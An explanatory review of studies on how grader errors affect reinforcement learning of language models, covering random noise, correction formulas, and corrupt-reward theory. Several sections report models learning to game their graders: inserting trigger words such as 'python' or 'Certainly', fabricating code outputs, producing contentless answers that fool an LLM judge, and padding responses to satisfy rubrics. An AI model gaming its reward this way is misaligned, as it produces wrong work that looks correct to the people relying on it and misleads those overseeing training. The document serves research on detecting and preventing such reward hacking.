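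Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the problems before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but whatever it is, a high score on this benchmark after noisy training is weak evidence that a model learned from the rewards. However, the failure at 50% in Lv and colleagues' experiment suggests that the direction of the rewards mattered there.

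Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on code. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP exercises, each with three unit tests, and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for every program in a group, making a new random choice each time. They then scored the trained models on 90 other exercises with the original tests.

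The average score late in training was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 0.01 of that at every noise rate tested up to 20%, and was 0.014 lower than without noise at 25% and 0.020 lower at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise because each setting had only three to six runs. The 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, and Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

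Some of the improvement may also come from better formatting rather than more correct programs. Programs without a properly marked code block received a penalty that the noise never altered, so the model could learn to format its answers even at 50% noise.

Flipping a whole group turns out to be a fairly mild kind of noise. It replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which reverses every advantage in the group exactly. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times its original value. When Plesner and colleagues compared different ways of applying 10% noise, the best scores were:

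| What flips together | Best score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900 | 4 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 6 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 2 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 2 |

Lv and colleagues had argued that flipping the rewards of individual answers could only slow learning and would barely affect the final result. But they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method with a second network, and GRPO's arithmetic favours Plesner and colleagues' finding. Suppose 20% of answers are correct and 10% of rewards flip. If rewards flip for whole groups at once, the average advantage gap between correct and incorrect answers is 0.8/0.40 = 2.0. If they flip separately for each answer, σ rises to 0.44 and the gap falls to 1.8.

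Separate flips also give different rewards to answers that deserve the same one. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the model learns nothing. But if the grader accepts one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Such mistakes average out over many updates, but they make each update less reliable.

Both experiments support the case for imperfect graders only when errors do not persist. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a question, and they state that this controlled noise does not represent errors that a grader makes consistently. Lv and colleagues report only the first 150 steps. At a batch size of 128, those steps could cover at most 19,200 of their 57,000 questions, so the model had little chance to see the same error twice.

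### Where the tolerance runs out

Some models cope with random errors much worse than others. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the grades on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between models to Llama's weaker reasoning, which held it back even without noise.

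Sampling error may also play a part. The equation for dw/dt describes the average update, while a real update depends on a limited number of answers. As J falls, the useful part of the update shrinks in proportion, but the random part does not. Making updates as reliable as they are at J = 1 would take roughly 1/J² times as many answers, or about 6 times as many at J = 0.4 and 25 times as many at J = 0.2. The loss matters most for a model that rarely finds a correct answer, because its signal is already weak.

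Slower learning can therefore lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Noise-corrected GRPO* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, and trained every model for 10 passes through the data. The last column of the table shows accuracy with their correction, which adjusts the rewards for known error rates.

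| Model | FPR, FNR | J | Perfect grader | Noisy grader | Noisy grader, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

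Across all their models, the loss from uncorrected noise ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of this loss may come from the training setup, because El Mansouri and colleagues had switched off the usual cap on the size of each change. In a short test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring a standard cap raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

Longer training can't remove the loss if the developer also penalises the policy for moving away from the base policy. Let D be the distance moved and β the strength of the penalty. Training against a grader with random errors then maximises

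FPR + J × R − βD = FPR + J × (R − (β/J)D)

The best policy is therefore the one that a perfect grader would produce with a penalty 1/J times as strong. If distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as is usual, this policy's odds of a correct answer are e^(J/β) times the base policy's. For example, if the base policy is right 20% of the time and β is 0.2, the best policy is right 97% of the time with a perfect grader and 89% of the time with a grader that has J = 0.7.

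El Mansouri and colleagues prove a corresponding result for GRPO, in which noise always lowers the accuracy at which training settles, but that accuracy stays above the base policy's. Rad and colleagues find the same kind of equilibrium and show that the penalty also prevents complete collapse when J is negative.

However, this effect probably explains little of the loss in the table. El Mansouri and colleagues used β = 0.01. With a value this small, their formula for GRPO gives an equilibrium above 99.9% even at J = 0.1, for any question that the base policy answers correctly one time in a hundred. Limited training and unreliable updates are more likely causes.

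Noise can also damage abilities that training did not target. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected noise in math training reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, the training program can allow for it. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. Their backward correction solves the equation for average grader reward for the true reward, and replaces each grader reward g with

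(g − FPR) / J

With false positives at 10% and false negatives at 20%, an accepted answer now receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which are their true rewards. The method requires knowing both error rates. It also becomes unstable when J is small, because dividing by J magnifies random variation along with the signal.

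The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It replaces advantages with a weight of FNR for each accepted answer and FNR − 1 for each rejected answer. In the example, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. On average, training therefore pushes down only wrong answers, which raises the share of correct answers because the probabilities must add up to one. The forward correction never divides by J, so it avoids the instability of the backward correction.

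Neither correction works when applied to the rewards before GRPO's usual calculation, because that calculation cancels any constant shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after the calculation.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real graders, Cai and colleagues' corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward.

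El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula as the backward correction, which requires both error rates. They estimated these from a labelled sample. For standard GRPO, they also replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of its value under a perfect grader. With the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, their correction for Dr. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%, their largest gain with a real grader. The other gains on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO were between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, two models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

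It is less clear why the corrections help. With random errors and positive J, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average. For Dr. GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. This has the same effect on the training objective as raising the learning rate by that factor and weakening the penalty to match. A fair comparison would therefore also tune the learning rate and penalty strength for the uncorrected method.

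Such side effects might also explain why Llama-3.2-1B did better with a corrected noisy grader (71.0%) than with a perfect one (65.7%). Removing bias alone should not produce that gain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as a form of regularisation, improving performance on new problems.

One comparison by El Mansouri and colleagues suggests that chance differences between runs are large. With standard GRPO, they corrected the rewards but not the standard deviation. By their algebra this should change almost nothing, because GRPO cancels the correction. Yet with one reward model, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. The fall looks more like random variation between runs, though they take it as confirmation that both parts of the correction are necessary. The full correction reached 79.1%, a gain of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the 3.7-point fall.

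The backward and forward corrections also depend on errors being random given correctness. If 2% of wrong outputs contain "python", the keyword grader has an FPR of 0.02 and a J of 0.98. The backward correction then gives (1 − 0.02)/0.98 = 1 to every accepted output, including the wrong ones that contain "python", and about −0.02 to other wrong outputs. The average over all wrong outputs is zero, consistent with the theorem, but a wrong output with the keyword still gets the same value as a correct one. The forward correction also gives these two outputs the same weight, 0.

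Estimating the error rates more accurately would not solve this problem. The formulas use only the grader's score, so they treat any two accepted answers to the same question alike. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when error rates vary between outputs, their method corrects only the average and leaves some bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. They also note that nobody has tested either team's method against an exploitable false positive, where training can raise the false-positive rate until J changes sign.

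## When a model can learn to trigger the grader's errors

With random errors, J stays the same throughout training. If the errors are systematic, the policy can raise the grader's false-positive rate as it learns, so J can start near 1 and end below zero even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

### Three kinds of answer

A small example shows how. Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a question:

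| Kind of answer | Share at the start | How often the grader accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong, with a trigger | 1% | 100% |
| Plain wrong | 79% | Never |

The simplest model of learning is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Each kind grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of kind i, fᵢ is its average grader reward, and f̄ is the average reward over all answers. In the solution, each share is proportional to its starting value times e^(fᵢt).

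At the start, the grader accepts 1 in 80 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 1.25% and J is 0.79. By the measures used for random errors, this is a good grader. Training then goes as follows:

| Time | Correct | Wrong, with trigger | Average grader reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 83% | 11% | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| 15 | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | −0.20 |
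| 30 | 5% | 95% | 0.99 | −0.20 |

The share x of correct answers still obeys dx/dt = J × x(1 − x), so the sign of J still determines whether x rises or falls. But J now falls as plain wrong answers disappear and the remaining wrong answers increasingly contain the trigger. Accuracy peaks at 83.5% when J reaches zero, at about t = 5.8, and then declines. Grader reward rises the whole time, so the decline can't be detected from the reward curve.

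The trigger starts out 20 times rarer than correct answers and gains on them by a factor of e^(0.2t), so it overtakes them at t = ln 20 / 0.2, or about 15. Making the trigger rarer helps surprisingly little. If it appeared in one answer in a million instead of one in a hundred, it would still overtake at about t = 61. (A real training run samples a limited number of answers, so it might never come across a trigger that rare.)

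If the grader instead accepts every correct answer, correct answers and trigger answers have the same reward, so their ratio stays at 20 to 1 and accuracy stalls at 20/21, or about 95%. In this model, the trigger takes over only if the grader accepts it more reliably than it accepts correct answers. False negatives that would only slow learning on their own can therefore give a trigger an advantage over correct answers.

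The takeover is slower than the replicator equation predicts. A language model converts internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent on those scores multiplies the change in each kind's score by that kind's current share. The replicator equation instead describes natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this link between the replicator equation and natural gradient ascent to derive a learning rule.

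Ordinary updates therefore favour whatever is already common. In the example, the trigger at first loses ground to correct answers, because its push is 0.01 × 0.83 while theirs is 0.20 × 0.63. Once plain wrong answers have almost gone, a trigger with a 1% share gains on correct answers about 50 times more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. It still takes over, but later. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that when two behaviours earn equal reward, the more common one pulls ahead at a rate proportional to the difference between their shares.

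### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens in real models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of three to six decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Each of the 500 steps used 64 new sums with four answers each, so the models could not memorise results. The researchers set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% with an exact grader. They then gave the grader one fault at a time and measured the trained models' accuracy on 500 new sums:

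| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects display formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts anything within 10% of the answer | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
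| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind the run with an exact grader but ends up close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then settles at a clearly lower level than in that run. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, usually almost to zero. The label "delay" fits one result only loosely, since OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the grader rejected half of its correct answers.

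The plateaus resemble the stall at 20/21. With a tolerance of 10%, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer to a sum then received the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. The Qwen model had become less reliable but had lost little of its ability. Given 16 attempts at each sum, it solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% after training with the exact grader.

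The "python" models wrote Python-like code for the sum, which nothing executed, and then made up its output. These answers were much less useful than normal solutions with the word "python" added, but they all got full reward, so training reinforced the made-up results along with the word.

The three outcomes also appeared with different random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Neither the starting error rate nor J predicts them. The word "python" was rare at the start, so the grader that caused the collapse initially looked almost perfect, while graders with false-positive or false-negative rates of 50% did far less damage.

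### Which triggers do the most damage

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the outputs that contain the trigger, compute each one's advantage using the true reward instead of the grader reward, and average the results:

C = average of A*(y) over outputs y that contain the trigger

Suppose the policy has a 20% chance of getting each sum right. The standard deviation of the true reward is 0.4, so a correct answer has a true advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of outputs with a certain phrase are correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25. If only 10% are correct, it is −0.25. A positive value means outputs with the phrase are better than average, so rewarding the phrase also rewards some good work.

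They tested the idea with phrases of three words that appeared in between 5% and 15% of OLMo3-7B's outputs before training. About 60 runs each used a different phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
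| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, even when they were fairly rare, because they spread together with correct answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common but tended to disappear if they were rare. The model trained with the phrase "reason step by" repeated its instructions over and over without answering.

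It is not obvious why a rare, harmful phrase should die out, since training uses the grader reward, which is always 1 for outputs with the phrase. Egashira and colleagues say that the true reward does not reinforce the phrase, but the model is not trained on the true reward. The softmax effect plausibly explains part of this, since a rare behaviour is reinforced weakly and correct answers can become dominant first. The boundary between rare and common is also uncertain. "Rare" here still means about one output in 20, and Egashira and colleagues note that single words follow the pattern less consistently than phrases do. For example, training with "python" collapsed despite a low initial false-positive rate.

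Whether a fault matters also depends on the model. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the "python" grader, the model never wrote the word, and it learned as well as with an exact grader. Some triggers are hard to learn. A grader that accepted any output within a certain length range usually only delayed learning, and the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%. It did more harm when the range was close to the length the model naturally wrote.

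Making the trigger less reliable reduced collapse, as the replicator equation suggests. When the grader accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, correct answers had a higher reward than those outputs, and the models no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. When the acceptance rate was 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger at all.

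The clearest evidence against judging a grader by its error rate comes from the tolerance fault. Egashira and colleagues cut the accepted range in half, so that the grader accepted only answers above the true one, or only answers below it. The new grader made strictly fewer errors on any set of outputs, yet the trained models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range trains the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true answer is 79.637 and the tolerance is 10%. With a two-sided range, a model whose arithmetic is imprecise is safest aiming at 79.637. If the grader accepts only errors on the high side, the model is safest aiming at the middle of the new range, about 83.6, which is too high.

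### Errors with no common trigger

A grader can also make systematic errors that a model can't exploit with a single habit, such as those caused by wrong reference answers. If the answer key lists 12 for a question whose correct answer is 15, the grader rewards 12 every time, but writing 12 earns nothing on other questions.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answers that a model is especially likely to give. They started with a dataset of mathematical problems whose reference answers were supposed to be Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. Earlier work had found that training on this dataset was nearly as good as training on correct answers. But when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, eight were right. They removed the 16.4% of problems whose reference answers were probably correct and trained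 the same model on the remaining 12,769.

The resulting model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, with no threshold below which the errors were harmless.

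Gupta and Joshi's survey classes these as errors that the policy can't exploit, but the model still earned about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong answers as on correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang describe a loop of confirmation bias, in which training rewards the model's existing mistakes and the model explores fewer alternatives. When given several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

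When every reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects all correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative on the training questions. Even so, the trained model did better than the base model on new questions when it had one attempt. This is probably because the wrong answers had little in common, so the model could not learn a general habit of being wrong.

Cai and colleagues' forward correction did not repair this damage. Human mistakes caused similar losses. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

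Zhang found much less harm from leaky unit tests. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python exercises, grading with either the original tests or the much larger later set, with five runs of each. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new exercises (90% interval from 0.42 higher to 0.74 lower). The share of accepted programs that failed the later tests barely changed over 400 steps, and it did not grow over 800 steps in two other model families.

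Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. He found the same characteristic wrong outputs in programs sampled from the untrained models in 9 of the 11 cases he examined. Sampling 16 programs per exercise before training also predicted well where the grader would later reward programs that failed the fuller tests. GRPO gives accepted programs for the same exercise equal advantages whether they are right or wrong, so it should do little to change the ratio between them.

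However, the small gap on new exercises is weak evidence that leaky tests are harmless. Even the better tests improved performance on new exercises of this type by less than 3 points, so the worse tests had little improvement to prevent. Zhang also limits his conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

### Why a shared trigger spreads

The replicator equation can't fully explain the "python" collapse. That grader accepted every correct answer, so under the equation the ratio of correct answers to "python" answers should have stayed constant. The equation treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Writing "python" earns reward on every sum, so every sum can reinforce the habit. The number that correctly answers one sum is usually wrong for another, and the general skill of adding decimals is harder to learn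 than writing "python".

Li and colleagues isolated this effect in a model small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. The model learned 64 single-digit multiplications, and the grader accepted the correct product and one wrong number for each. The accepted wrong number was different for every question in one version and the same for all 64 in another. The grader's false-positive rate over all possible answers was the same in both versions.

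| | Wrong share of accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, different wrong numbers | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, one shared wrong number | 16.0% | 84.0% |

When a wrong number earns reward on only one question, training on that question makes the number more likely, but training on the other 63 makes it less likely. If it earns reward on every question, training on any of them makes it more likely. Li and colleagues checked this explanation by giving each question its own parameters, and the difference between the two cases disappeared.

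Results for the shared wrong number varied widely between runs. In half of the ten runs, it became less common among accepted answers than before training, and one run that collapsed pulled up the average. When Li and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the shared number spread in all ten runs, and its share of accepted answers rose by an average of 60 percentage points. At still higher rates, even wrong numbers accepted on only one question spread. The comparison between shared and unshared errors is therefore more reliable than a prediction of whether a particular error will spread.

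Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagree because the grader errors they examined differ in how widely they are shared across questions. Zhang's unit tests accept different wrong programs for different exercises, whereas Egashira's keyword works on every question. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has varied how widely an error is shared in a full-sized language model while holding everything else constant. If it is right, a developer should first stop the grader from accepting mistakes that the model repeats across questions. In Li and colleagues' model, two repairs that removed the same number of grader errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

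Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general account for graders that accept every correct answer. Let p be the share of outputs that the grader accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. Accuracy is then p(1 − q), and it falls while grader reward rises if

p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt

The left side is the accuracy lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the grader accepts more answers. For example, if the grader accepts 80% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, then when the acceptance rate rises by one percentage point, accuracy falls if the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises by more than about 1.1 points.

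Moya and colleagues show that two effects determine whether q grows. First, wrong accepted answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, which always pushes q up. Second, what the model learns from correct answers also affects q. If the changes that make correct answers more likely help the wrong accepted answers even more, q grows faster. If they favour correct answers, they can outweigh the first effect. A larger q strengthens the first effect, which creates a feedback loop. But the balance between the two effects changes as the model learns, so growth at one point in training doesn't mean that q will keep growing.

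### Exploiting ordinary graders

Models also learn to exploit faults that nobody added deliberately. Huang and colleagues compared rule-based answer checkers with graders that include a language model. In their combined grader, a rule-based checker assessed each answer first, and the language model reconsidered only the answers the checker rejected. Using an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters for the second step raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on mathematical tests to 57.3, from 55.0 with rules alone.

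They then fine-tuned the second model to be a better grader. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply, while the reward according to GPT-4o, which served as the reference, later fell steeply. The policy's best average score was only 55.6, and its performance eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to produce outputs with no real content that the grader accepted, a weakness that language-model judges often have.

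The off-the-shelf grader had similar weaknesses when Huang and colleagues tested it directly, but the policy did not exploit them during training. They suspect the policy was not capable enough to find them. If so, a more capable one might. A third grader, xVerify-3B-Ia, gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. It was much harder to fool, and its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward. Huang and colleagues recommend graders of this type, although they trained a policy against only one.

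For tasks without a single right answer, developers often grade responses with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the graders' verdicts with those of three leading models, which they treated as a better reference but not as the truth.

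Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the last check, and calculated the share that all three reference models rejected:

| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong grader it improved until the end. Mistakes could have made up more of the new credits just because real improvements were running out, but that would not explain the drop on HealthBench.

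The weak grader mostly erred by giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. Training increased the number of mistakes but hardly changed the mix. The strong grader made similar mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

A better grader doesn't fix faults in the rubric. After training on medical questions with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses to the base model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the base model's responses on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and very little was for avoiding errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once,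 so they couldn't measure how much these results vary between training runs.

Two other studies added known faults to more realistic graders. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave rubric judges specific biases. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a faulty grader while an exact grader scored every output. One grader that accepted too much reduced true reward in every repeated run, and a second did more damage. Auditing the graders predicted what kind of outcome each run would have, provided the audit measured both the direction of the graders'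 errors and how well they ranked outputs.

### What the survey concludes

Gupta and Joshi conclude from a survey of 58 studies that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. The structure determines whether training is delayed, levels off or collapses, and the rate affects the size of the loss in each case. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are very rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't learn to trigger tend to reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

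Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they tested different kinds of errors, and each can be right about the kind it tested. Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect grader good enough after testing random flips, while Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive after testing wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Several main results come from a single run or one combination of policy and grader. The survey found audits of graders for agents that carry out long tasks, but no studies that trained a policy against those graders.

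Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of theory the largest gap. Rad and colleagues can predict the direction of learning from J when errors are random, but Gupta and Joshi's survey found no equivalent for exploitable errors under GRPO. Moya and colleagues and Li and colleagues have since begun to develop this theory, but their conditions depend on how the model's parameters link different answers, which a developer can't determine from a grader's error rate.

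## What cannot be learned from the grader's scores alone

A learner could ignore its grader's wrong verdicts if it knew which ones they were, but it can't work this out from the scores alone, however many it collects and however cleverly it checks them for bias. The theorems that prove this also help to show what further information would be enough.

### Different graders, same scores

A policy's average grader reward is FPR + J × R, where R is the share of its outputs that are correct. A learner can measure this average as precisely as it likes, but it then has one equation with three unknowns. All of these fit an acceptance rate of 50%:

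| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Correct outputs | Accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 50% | 50% |

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Accuracy is not identifiable here, because more scores only narrow the margin of error around 50%.

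Tracking the acceptance rate during training doesn't help either, because each new policy has its own unknown accuracy. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60%, accuracy has risen from 50% to 60% under the perfect grader, risen from 20% to 40% under the grader with rates of 0.9 and 0.4, and fallen from 50% to 40% under the inverted one. If the rise came from a trigger, accuracy may not have changed at all.

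The exception is a grader that makes errors independently each time, because the learner can detect them by submitting the same output repeatedly. A perfect grader would always repeat its verdict, while the grader with rates of 0.9 and 0.4 would give different verdicts in 42% of pairs of gradings. Three independent verdicts on each output are enough to recover the accuracy and both error rates, provided J is positive. But repetition can't reveal systematic errors, because they recur every time.

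### The corrupt-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the problem for any learner that acts and observes rewards. Their environment has finitely many states, each with a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The learner observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where the corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state. In an uncorrupted state, it leaves the reward unchanged. One of their examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, which earned a high score while it lost every race. Another is an imagined house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so that the corruption function there turns any true reward into 1. For a model trained against a grader, a state corresponds to a question together with an output, and R̂ is the grader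 reward.

The learner knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Everitt and colleagues' main negative result, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem, assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under these assumptions, any learner's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

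The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function turns a true reward x into Cₛ(1 − x). The observed reward is then

Cₛ(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

which is the same as before. Since the learner sees the same rewards in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of G over T steps in the original world, it earns T − G in the mirror world.

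Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any behaviour could earn in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then T − m, so the learner's regrets are

- M − G in the original world
- (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror world

These add up to M − m whatever the learner does, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The largest possible regret in the original world is also M − m. Choosing the original world with the greatest M − m gives the theorem.

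For example, suppose a learner chooses between two outputs 100 times, and the grader always scores one output 1 and the other 0. If the learner always picks the high-scoring output, its regret is 0 when the grader is right and 100 when the grader's scores are inverted. If it tosses a coin each time, its expected regret is 50 in both cases, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their premise is extreme. If every corruption is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one, so they don't find the result surprising. With rewards of 0 and 1, correct and wrong outputs change places in the mirror world while the verdicts stay the same, so a grader with index J becomes one with index −J. A developer who knows that J is positive can therefore rule out the mirror world. Assuming that J is positive is usually reasonable at the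 start of training, but a learnable trigger can make the assumption false later.

### Why a cap on errors is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next looked for a more realistic premise. They assumed that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They rejected the assumption that true and observed rewards never differ by more than a small amount, because all their examples violate it. The shower, for example, has the highest possible observed reward and little or no true reward.

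The environment is also easy by design. The learner can reach any state from any other and can stay in any state, and good states are common. For instance, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least ½.

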